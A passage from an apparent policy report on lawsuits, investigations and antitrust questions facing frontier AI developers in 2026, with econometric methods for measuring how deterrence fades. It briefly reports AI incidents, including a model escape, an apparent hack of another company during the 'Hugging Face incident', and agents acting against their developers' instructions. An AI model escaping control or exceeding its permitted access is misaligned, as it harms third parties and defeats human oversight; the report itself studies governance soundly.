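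The nonprofits are suing five companies at once, which avoids OpenAI's objection that a case against it alone would just help its rivals. But as private plaintiffs under California's Unfair Competition Law, they have to show that they themselves lost money or property, a requirement that doesn't apply to the attorney general. There is no reported ruling on the request.

On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers. The *New York Post*, which first reported the investigation, said it had been under way for months, according to the Associated Press (2026). In mid-October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. It wants documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and reportedly plans to question senior executives, according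 to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The FTC's legal theory is that the companies may have violated consumer-protection law, but so far it has not publicly accused either of doing so or proposed a remedy.

The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, the Associated Press reported. Nobody can enforce the accord itself in court, but a company that advertises its compliance and then doesn't comply could face the kind of deception claim that California has brought.

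Federal policy could also weaken the state cases. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling his administration to work with Congress on a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. If Congress adopted a standard that overrode state law, some of these claims could lose their legal basis before a judge decided them.

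### The alleged breach of California's AI law

California also has a law written specifically for frontier AI developers, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. In September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking this law at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

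The accusation concerns the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May. It commits the company to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without giving any of them a tier.

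OpenAI says it is confident it complies. It assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach. That defence may be reasonable for cyberattack risk, where OpenAI gave Astra the highest rating, but it is less convincing for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the older framework doesn't assess that risk.

If the accusation is right, OpenAI failed to meet the requirement with the first model it released after publishing the framework. That would resemble Facebook's early breach of its first privacy order more than a constraint fading over time. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

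Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that companies are free to choose their own rules but must then follow them. A law that works this way gives developers a reason to promise less, because a vaguer policy is harder to violate. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, though there is no evidence that the law prompted this. A regulator that measured only whether developers kept their promises could therefore report better compliance while the promises weakened.

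### One year of OpenAI's memorandum

The longest record of compliance comes from an agreement that OpenAI signed with Bonta on 27 October 2025, while restructuring its business. The restructuring plan, which had to satisfy California and Delaware, left a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new for-profit company. A year later, critics of the arrangement published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which compares the company's behaviour with the agreement. The *Report Card* is advocacy, and its grades reflect its creators' view that OpenAI was never likely to put its mission before profit, but it dates some of the company's actions.

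One easily checked requirement was that the foundation appoint, within a year, a director who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026. According to the report card, this was about six weeks before the deadline and raised the number of such directors from one to two out of 11. The two directors OpenAI added in July sit on both boards.

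The report card acknowledges that OpenAI met the minimum requirement, but suggests that the appointment was a public relations move after the Hugging Face incident. The deadline is enough to explain the timing, since OpenAI had nothing to gain under the memorandum by making the appointment earlier. California's investigation had also become public only a few days before, so we can't tell from the date which of these pressures mattered.

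Another, vaguer requirement is that the foundation give its Safety and Security Committee adequate staff and resources. The committee exists, but according to the report card, a few part-time directors are unlikely to be able to do the job. The report card also criticises OpenAI for closing four safety teams in about two years, including the Preparedness team shortly before the July incident. Some of those closures predate the memorandum, and a company can move safety staff into other teams without doing less safety work. The coalition Not For Private Gain complained about the committee as early as November 2025, so this too looks like a dispute over whether OpenAI ever did enough.

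OpenAI rejects the broader charge that it neglects safety. In response to California's lawsuit, it said it takes misaligned behaviour by its models seriously and has worked constructively with the attorney general's office. It has also created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. These claims, like the report card's criticisms, are hard to check without knowing the committee's staff, budget and decisions.

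We therefore can't learn much from the memorandum about whether constraints fade after its first year. OpenAI had most of a year to appoint a director, which takes one decision. Keeping a safety committee properly staffed takes money every year, but no public measure shows whether OpenAI is doing so. Neither claim in California's November lawsuit is for breach of the memorandum.

### The order of events

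The table lists the enforcement actions beside what the companies did at about the same time. A shared row does not mean that one caused the other.

| Enforcement action | Conduct at about that time | Later reversal or latest position |
|---|---|---|
| California memorandum, 27 October 2025 | OpenAI Foundation appoints a nonprofit-only director, 9 September 2026 | No known reversal; critics dispute the safety committee's resources |
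| None | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, 24 February | Anthropic pauses some work in the summer anyway |
| Florida lawsuit, 1 June | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for teenagers, August | Case pending |
| None; Hugging Face incident, July | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and postpones its largest run | Largest run restarts, 28 August |
| None; Anthropic discloses its own incidents, 30 July | Anthropic pauses riskier training | Pause lasts several weeks |
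| California investigation, public by early September | OpenAI pauses its most capable models after another escape | Training resumes, 1 October |
| Florida motion, 28 September | News emerges that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra comes out, 17 November; motion pending on 12 November |
| FTC confirms investigation, 30 September; sends demands, mid-October | No public change clearly linked to it | No public charges |
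| Eight state lawsuits, 14 October | No public change clearly linked to them | No reported ruling on remedies |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit, 12 November | No public change clearly linked to it | No reported ruling on remedies |
| California lawsuit, 16 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra the next day | No reported ruling on remedies |

The summer pauses followed incidents and came before every lawsuit discussed here except Florida's, which at that stage was mainly about children and violence. Anthropic also paused, although the ten states sued only OpenAI. This suggests that the incidents mattered more than the lawsuits in the decisions to pause.

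Companies can also react to a lawsuit they expect. OpenAI's lawyers must have realised in July that hacking another company might lead to a lawsuit, and the FTC may already have been investigating. Fear of legal action could therefore have contributed to the pauses, especially in September, when California's investigation was public. But OpenAI also had to worry about customers, investors and another escape, which gave it other reasons to pause at the same times.

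The end of the September pause is also weak evidence that deterrence faded. OpenAI resumed training a day after the FTC confirmed its investigation and three days after Florida asked for a ban, so the perceived risk of a penalty probably rose that week, if it changed at all. OpenAI's explanation, that it had made the repairs it wanted, fits the timing better than a loss of fear does. OpenAI must have prepared GPT-6.2 Astra long before California sued, so it would be wrong to read the model's release as defiance of the state.

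The lawsuits may have changed things that outsiders can't see, such as how often lawyers review a test or who has to approve one. Even if they did, it is too early to measure residual deterrence because the cases are still open. Grande (2026) reported that the leaders of both companies were still calling for tighter rules on 30 November and citing their own pauses in support. Both companies have unusually strong reasons to be careful while they are seeking credit for caution and several attorneys general are looking for evidence against OpenAI.

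The enforcers' interest may be harder to sustain. AI companies in California attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, according to an August count cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and half of it was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money has helped turn the state's budget deficit into a projected surplus. California is therefore suing a company whose growth helps pay for its public services, and an order that slowed that growth would also cost the state money.

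## Antitrust law and the pace of AI development

AI developers that stop fearing antitrust law could scale faster or slower, so the effect is harder to predict than when factories stop fearing pollution fines and pollute more. A case against a partnership, an exclusive contract or a dominant company could slow a developer down by limiting its money, chips or customers. But a case against an agreement between rivals could stop several developers from slowing down together. Whether weaker deterrence would be good or bad for safety therefore depends on which of these kinds of conduct the law is deterring.

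### Cases that could limit money, chips and customers

In January 2024 the FTC ordered the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft and the developers Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over information about their investments and partnerships. Lina Khan, then its chair, said the agency was examining whether these ties let dominant firms "exert undue influence or gain privileged access", according to O'Brien's *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*. Both developers relied on their partners for money and computing power, so an order undoing the deals could have slowed their model training.

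No such order came. The inquiry ended in January 2025 with a staff report, which described contracts that gave cloud companies a share of AI developers' revenue and some influence over the developers, and required the developers to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that these terms could harm competition but didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. The partnerships continued. Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, according to *The "Safety" Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral.

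ChatGPT users have also sued Microsoft, claiming that it undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. If the users were right that the contract held OpenAI back, a court that struck it down early would have given OpenAI access to more chips and helped it scale faster.

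The Google search case came closer to cutting off a developer's funding. After a judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, the Justice Department proposed making it sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. The department dropped that demand in March 2025. The judge's September 2025 remedy bars Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its Gemini AI app and requires it to share some search data with qualified competitors, which could include AI companies. These terms are more likely to help Google's AI rivals than to slow anyone's training. In May 2026, the judge refused Google's request to suspend part of the judgment during the appeals, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

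Elon Musk added antitrust claims to his lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2024. He and his AI company, then called xAI, alleged that OpenAI had pressed investors not to fund its competitors. They also asked the court to block OpenAI's restructuring, which OpenAI wanted partly to raise more money, but the judge refused in March 2025. Even if Musk had won on the investor claim, the main effect would probably have been to free money for other developers, including xAI.

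None of these cases is known to have slowed the training of a frontier model. They may have had effects that outsiders can't see, such as deterring two companies from proposing a merger they expected the FTC to oppose. But the visible remedies and demands would mostly have moved resources from one developer to another.

### Would more competition speed up scaling?

The AI industry may already be more competitive than it looks. Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that training the best model is enormously expensive, but other companies can match it about six months later for a fraction of the cost. A leader that spends three extra months on safety tests therefore gives up half its lead. If an antitrust remedy shortens that lead, each month of caution uses up a larger share of it.

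Goldstein and Salib also give a reason to expect antitrust action to slow AI development. Companies invest in innovation because they hope to earn the money back, and some market power makes that easier. Antitrust action that reduced expected profits could discourage investors from paying for the next large training run. Goldstein and Salib regard slower innovation as a drawback, though people worried about risky scaling might welcome it.

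Both could be true, because competition affects how long a company waits to release a model it has already trained, while expected profits affect whether it can afford to train another. Investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI companies in 2026, so funding doesn't seem to have been the main constraint. For now, a remedy that strengthened rival developers would probably speed up releases more than it discouraged investment.

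### The lawsuit over a joint slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down. He proposed that developers give independent evaluators employee-like access to their systems, and that companies in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and limits. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, these could cover the computing power used in training, the design of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. The last step would be a worldwide agreement that included undemocratic governments. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the proposals the same day.

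Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. As evidence of earlier coordination, they cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

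Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation.

The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that an agreement existed. US courts don't normally treat it as a conspiracy when competitors simply watch and copy each other, and praising a rival's essay is not the same as promising to delay a model. The plaintiffs must also show that they were worse off. Legal 500 describes a recent case in which consumers claimed that Google's search contracts had held back innovation. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. AI subscribers could face the same problem, especially since OpenAI's summer pauses came before Amodei's essay and followed a serious incident.

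The case was still going in November. Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, reported that SpaceXAI had tried to split off the claims against it and take them to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed. On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to separate the claims. There is no reported ruling on whether the companies agreed to anything.

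Triple damages can make even a weak antitrust case a deterrent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a joint slowdown lasts six months and makes AI 5 per cent less valuable to 100 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month. The subscribers lose $600 million, so the damages are $1.8 billion, and any one of the companies could have to pay the full amount. If a company's lawyers put the chance of that at 10 per cent, its expected penalty is $180 million.

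Most of the benefit of avoiding an AI disaster would go to people outside the company. If the slowdown is worth only $45 million to the company, the threat of a lawsuit deters it until the perceived risk falls below 2.5 per cent, which takes two years if that risk halves every year. But a price-fixing agreement worth $450 million would be profitable from the start, despite the same expected penalty. Antitrust damages can therefore deter an agreement meant to benefit the public more easily than one meant to raise profits. However, a joint slowdown might save the companies billions in training costs, which would make it more attractive to them and give a court more reason to doubt their motives.

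### When could developers lawfully pause together?

Anthropic had said before the September essay that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In June, the legal researcher Nicholas Felstead examined that idea in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). The paper starts from the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat some kinds, including agreements to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. A promise not to develop or release new models looks a lot like a restriction on output.

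The legal risk depends on how developers arrange the pause. Felstead considers a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, the others pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the problem is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little risk because there is no agreement. A formal agreement to pause could be illegal per se.

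In a third version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output. Two recent appeals court rulings on casino hotels show how uncertain the result could be. In July 2026, one court revived a claim that Atlantic City hotels had conspired by giving confidential data to the same pricing software and largely following its recommendations. Another court rejected a similar case about Las Vegas hotels in 2025, Legal 500 reports, though the allegations differed. An auditor that collects confidential test results and tells rivals when to stop could raise the same question. The slowdown lawsuit is in California, where the Las Vegas ruling is binding.

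Felstead's main difficulty is that whatever makes a pause effective also helps prove that an agreement exists. Developers won't trust a pause unless they can check that the others have stopped and penalize any company that cheats. A plaintiff could use those terms to show exactly what the companies had agreed.

A safety justification might fail even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to dangerous work, and the court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead accepts that AI may be different, because a disaster could harm many people who never bought the product, and a court might be more willing to accept a pause that depended on test results. But a company's lawyers can't be confident of that before a judge rules.

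Using independent evaluators avoids much of the antitrust problem. If each developer independently chooses to admit evaluators, and the evaluators publish their findings, each company can see whether its rivals have slowed down and set its own pace. Holland & Knight notes that this part of Amodei's proposal doesn't require competitors to coordinate. The weakness is that any company can speed up again without breaking a promise to the others.

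### An exemption, guidance or neither

In his essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported that by early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. OpenAI had sounded less concerned in September. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that Altman said the company didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin.

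Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, was suspicious of companies that wanted both safety rules and permission to coordinate. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, according to an analysis published by Mondaq. His worry makes sense if rules are expensive to follow, because large developers could help design rules that small ones can't afford to follow, then use the exemption to avoid competing with each other. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Still, a narrow permission to discuss test results would shield large developers from competition much less than permission to agree on release dates.

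Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming on 17 September. He offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern but said that none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The department was considering whether to update a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing information on cyberattacks. Only five days had passed since the essay, so the lack of requests doesn't show that the companies were insincere.

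Several current and former officials think existing law is enough. According to Mondaq, Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said that legitimate cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Developers' behaviour partly supports him. Perfil reports that OpenAI said in September it had already spent several weeks working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes an information-sharing arrangement that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had set up in 2025.

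But these examples involve sharing information, and Kanter's argument doesn't settle what happens when rivals agree to stop training. The 2014 statement covered technical details such as the signs of an attack, while training investment and release dates are much closer to what competitors must normally decide alone. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can discourage cooperation even if the fear is legally unfounded. The September lawsuit makes this more believable, since the plaintiffs filed it within a week of some public statements.

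It is hard to say how much cooperation legal uncertainty has prevented, because a developer that doesn't want to pause loses nothing by saying it would if the law allowed. One test would be for the companies to send the Justice Department a detailed plan and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan. If a company refused to join after a favourable answer, antitrust law would be a less convincing excuse.

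Most of the antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed an exemption but saw value in official guidance. One preferred guidance partly because agencies can easily change or withdraw it, but that also makes it less reliable for a developer planning a pause that might last years. In December 2024 the outgoing Biden administration withdrew guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors, and the agencies were still working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026). Guidance also can't stop private plaintiffs or states from suing, although judges may find it persuasive.

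### Four outcomes

The table sets out what would happen to risky scaling if deterrence lasted or faded in each case.

| What antitrust law deters | Deterrence lasts | Deterrence fades |
|---|---|---|
| Deals that give a developer money, chips or customers | That developer scales more slowly, but its rivals may speed up | The deals resume and the developer can scale faster |
| Agreements between rivals to slow down | Each developer has to pause alone or keep racing | A joint pause becomes easier, but so does a cartel that claims to be about safety |

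Lasting fear of large deals among developers would improve safety only if it left the industry as a whole with less computing power. Blocking Microsoft from supplying OpenAI would do little if Microsoft then sold the same computing time to another developer. Once the fear fades, a developer that gets a large deal can grow again, though it may also worry less about being overtaken.

Lasting fear of antitrust liability for a joint slowdown is more clearly bad for safety, at least if developers want to slow down and none will do so alone. If the fear fades, they can agree to slow down, but they still have to want to and be able to check that the others comply. The companies that Goldstein and Salib describe as following six months behind would also have to join, or a long pause might only change which company leads. If the fear fades for every kind of agreement, the same companies could also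 fix prices or divide up customers, which would not make any model safer.

Antitrust law's deterrent effects on partnerships and on joint slowdowns probably won't fade at the same time. The pressure on partnerships has come largely from federal agencies, whose priorities can change with an election. Developers' fear of being sued over a joint slowdown also depends on private plaintiffs, who generally have four years to sue. Even if federal officials tolerate a pause today, a state or a group of subscribers could sue over it in 2029. If private suits provide most of the deterrence, as they seemed to for the bakers in the price-fixing study, developers could be free to expand through partnerships but still afraid to slow down together.

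Felstead argues that the antitrust problem would largely disappear if Congress required developers to pause when a model crossed a set danger threshold, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. A court order that restrained several developers at once, like the one the nonprofits are seeking, might have a similar effect. Development could then slow even if companies still feared making private agreements with their rivals.

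## How to detect fading at an AI developer

Nobody has yet measured how long legal action restrains a frontier AI developer. The main cases against OpenAI are still open, and no public dataset records the relevant conduct from month to month. Economists have measured fading in paper mills, school districts and taxpayers. Because there are so few frontier developers, the same methods will give only tentative estimates at first, and firm conclusions will take much longer.

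### Four ways to follow an effect over time

An event study, which Lutz used for school districts, estimates a separate effect for each period after an enforcement action. For developer i in quarter t, the model is

y(i,t) = a(i) + c(t) + Σ b(k) · D(i,t,k) + e(i,t)

Here y is a measure of conduct, such as the days between finishing safety tests and releasing a model. The term a(i) is the developer's usual level of y, c(t) is the effect of whatever influenced every developer in that quarter, and e(i,t) is unexplained variation. D(i,t,k) equals 1 if someone sued the developer k quarters earlier, and 0 otherwise. Each b(k) is therefore the effect of a lawsuit after k quarters, and the effect is fading if b(k) shrinks towards zero as k grows. Researchers also estimate coefficients for the quarters before the lawsuit. If those differ clearly from zero, the developer's conduct was already changing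 differently from its rivals' before it was sued.

A developer might face an investigation, a lawsuit and a fine within two years, which makes it unclear when to start counting. A distributed-lag model relates current conduct to all past enforcement, grouped by age:

y(i,t) = a(i) + c(t) + d1 · F1(i,t) + d2 · F2(i,t) + d3 · F3(i,t) + e(i,t)

F1 counts the actions in the past year, F2 those from one to two years ago, and F3 those from two to three years ago. If d2 is half of d1, half of the effect disappears in a year.

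In a companion to his earlier review, also called *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack (2008) proposed models of this kind that the EPA's own staff could run. He tried simple versions on steel and paper mills and got results close to those of more elaborate studies. Steel mills that regulators had inspected one to two years earlier were 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to comply than other mills. Using past enforcement also reduces reverse causality, which arises because regulators pursue companies that are behaving badly, so enforcement and bad conduct tend to occur together even when enforcement works.

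If enforcers sue several developers at different times, researchers can use staggered difference-in-differences. They compare the change at each newly sued developer with the change at developers that nobody has sued yet, then average the results by time since the lawsuit. Developers sued earlier make a poor comparison, especially if the effect of a lawsuit fades. Suppose a new lawsuit makes one developer wait 10 days longer before release, while the delay caused by an older lawsuit at another developer shrinks by 4 days. Comparing the two would put the effect of the new lawsuit at 14 days instead of 10.

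Rivals that nobody has sued aren't a reliable comparison either, because the lawsuit may have made them more careful too. Shimshack and Ward found that a fine affected neighbouring paper mills almost as much as the fined mill, so comparing them would have missed most of the effect. The same comparison among AI developers would measure only how much more the lawsuit affected its target than its rivals. If the rivals became less careful first, that difference would grow, and the lawsuit's effect would seem to be increasing while its total effect was fading.

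Survival analysis suits rare violations. It follows each developer from an enforcement action to its next violation and estimates the hazard, which is the probability of a violation this month for a developer that hasn't had one yet. With exponential fading, the hazard t years after the action is

h(t) = h0 · [1 − r · exp(−λt)]

where h0 is the ordinary hazard and r is the initial reduction. If the ordinary hazard is 10 per cent a month, and the action cuts it by 60 per cent with a half-life of one year, the hazard is 4 per cent at first, 7 per cent after one year and 8.5 per cent after two. Developers that still haven't violated when the study ends count as having lasted at least that long.

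This method has two weaknesses that could hide fading. First, the least careful developers violate early and leave the sample, so the average hazard among the rest may stay low even as each of them becomes less cautious. Second, researchers know only about detected violations, and enforcers detect fewer when they turn to other matters, so the time to the next known violation can grow while deterrence weakens.

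To get a half-life from an event study, researchers can plot the logarithm of b(k) against time. Under exponential decay the points fall on a straight line with slope −λ, which gives the half-life. With only two estimates, b1 and a later b2, taken m quarters apart, it is

half-life = m · ln 2 / ln(b1/b2)

Researchers can't take the logarithm of an estimate that is zero or negative, and estimates often are once an effect is small. They then have to fit the curve to the original estimates.

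### What to measure

The table lists six kinds of conduct that researchers could track.

| Measure | Are the data public? | How a company could improve the number without improving safety |
|---|---|---|
| Days between finishing safety tests and release | Release dates are; test dates usually aren't | End the tests early, then wait without studying the results |
| Length of pauses | Only if the company announces both the start and the end | Pause work that was due to stop anyway |
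| Delay in reporting incidents | Report dates often are; discovery dates usually come from the company | Call fewer events incidents, or record a later discovery date |
| Edits to published safety frameworks | Yes, through archived copies | Keep the wording and interpret it more loosely |
| Outside access before release | Partly, through companies' reports and surveys | Give testers more time with a version that differs from the released one |
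| Safety staffing | Rarely | Move ordinary product staff into a team with "safety" in its name |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the most detailed public answers on several of these. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, surveyed nine companies and received answers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. It asked about the longest continuous access any outside tester had before release, and two companies chose "more than two weeks". OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished their tests only after the model was in wide use inside the company, which would not show up in a measure that counts only days before public release.

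The survey also asked whether companies had released the same version they had tested. Google DeepMind said it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final tests and hadn't mentioned them in the model's summary documentation. The changes may well have been harmless, but an outsider can't compare safety testing over time without knowing which version the testers had.

Staffing is even harder to track. The survey asked for the number of technical employees in each safety team, but only Z.ai gave a figure (more than ten). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta listed teams or research areas instead, which alone can't show whether staffing is rising or falling.

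Without the date a pause ended, a researcher can overestimate its length. OpenAI's pause in September lasted 11 days, but a researcher relying on public announcements would have recorded it as 33 days because news of its end came late.

The number of reported incidents is an ambiguous sign of fading. A developer that installs better monitoring will catch more rule-breaking by its agents, so its incident count will rise even if their behaviour hasn't changed. The time from discovery to report is a better measure because better detection doesn't automatically lengthen it.

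### Indexes that already follow developers

The Future of Life Institute's index comes closest to a regular record. It has appeared four times since November 2024, and the July 2026 edition kept 35 indicators from the previous one and added two. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that the December 2025 edition was the first in which five leading companies took part in the survey. The institute can't verify the companies' answers, and the respondents change between editions. For example, xAI did not submit answers for the 2026 edition.

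OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between those two editions. The drop can't be a sign of fading after the 2026 lawsuits, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, two days after Florida sued and before the Hugging Face incident. The July edition may therefore be useful later as a record of conduct before most of the legal action.

The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as erosion of the voluntary safety system. These edits to published pledges are more useful than the grades for measuring fading, since anyone can date them and compare the old wording with the new. The grades average the opinions of expert reviewers, who decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.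 One reviewer joined the panel in 2026, and news of a lawsuit could influence the others even if a company's conduct stayed the same.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, shows how a change in measurement can resemble fading. It scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports an average score of 37 in October 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average rose to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

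But the 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* was the first to change the original questions. It also raised the standard for several of them and scored companies such as DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Companies may well have become more secretive, but the average scores can't show by how much. Scoring one year's disclosures under both the old and the new questions would separate the effect of the new questions from changes in what companies disclose.

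Several narrower trackers exist. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates companies' published safety frameworks and updated its ratings in July 2026. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman built AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, but last updated both in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. Trackers also depend on someone's attention, and one that is no longer updated will lack data for the years when fading would appear.

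### A lawsuit against one of five developers

Suppose there are five developers, A to E, and a state sues A. The figures in the table are invented. They show how many more days each developer waited between finishing its safety tests and releasing a model than it did on average in the year before the lawsuit. Negative figures mean a shorter wait. The last column is the change at A minus the average change at the four rivals.

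| Quarter after lawsuit | A (sued) | B | C | D | E | Rivals' average | Estimated effect on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | −1 | 7 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 13 | −3 | 6 | −5 | −2 | −1 | 14 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 | −4 | −1 | 11 |
| 4 | 8 | −4 | 3 | −4 | −3 | −2 | 10 |
| 5 | 6 | −1 | −2 | −4 | −1 | −2 | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | −3 | −5 | −2 | −2 | −3 | 7 |
| 7 | 2 | −1 | −6 | −4 | −1 | −3 | 5 |
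| 8 | 1 | −3 | −7 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 5 |

The effect falls from 16 days to 5. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the eight estimates gives a λ of about 0.18 per quarter, so the half-life is 3.9 quarters, or just under a year. The yearly averages are consistent with this, as the effect roughly halves from 12.75 days in the first year to 6.25 in the second.

Comparing A with its rivals changes this estimate considerably. A's figures alone imply a half-life of just over two quarters, but part of A's decline came from an industry-wide trend toward releasing models sooner after testing.

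So far this looks like good evidence of a strong effect that fades. A placebo test checks this by treating each of the other developers in turn as if the state had sued it instead, and comparing it with the remaining four. If the real lawsuit had no effect, A's result should not stand out from the others.

In the first year A does stand out, with an effect of 12.75 days, while the pretend effects range from −6.9 to 4.3 days. But if the lawsuit had no effect and every developer was equally likely to show the largest change, A would still come first one time in five. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there was no effect, is therefore 0.20, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. It would still be 0.20 if A had waited an extra year before each release, because the test uses only A's rank.

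The evidence of fading is weaker still. From the first year to the second, the estimated effect on A shrinks by 6.5 days, but the placebo estimate for C, which nobody sued, shrinks by 8.4 days. A's decline ranks second of five, which gives a p-value of 0.40. The half-life of 3.9 quarters is calculated correctly, but these data can't show that the lawsuit's effect faded.

### Why more quarters don't solve the problem

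In *Inference with few treated units*, Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) review the methods for studies like this and note that a comparison across companies needs at least 10 untreated companies to detect an effect at the 10 per cent level, and 20 at the 5 per cent level. If an enforcer sued one of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, the lowest possible p-value would be 0.11. With the 13 companies in Stanford's index it would be about 0.08, but some of those are too different from a frontier developer to be a good comparison.

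Standard software could easily hide this problem. Alvarez and colleagues simulated studies with one treated unit, 100 untreated ones and no real effect. A common test that should have reported a false effect 5 per cent of the time did so 84 per cent of the time. With only one treated unit, the test cannot estimate how much that unit varies by chance, and effectively treats that variation as zero. A very precise estimate from a study of one lawsuit should therefore make readers suspicious.

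Researchers can instead check how unusual A's conduct after the lawsuit is compared with its normal variation before it. To reach the 5 per cent significance level, they need about 20 quarters of data, nearly all from before the lawsuit, and A's conduct must have varied in much the same way throughout. Few measures of an AI developer's conduct will have been that stable for five years.

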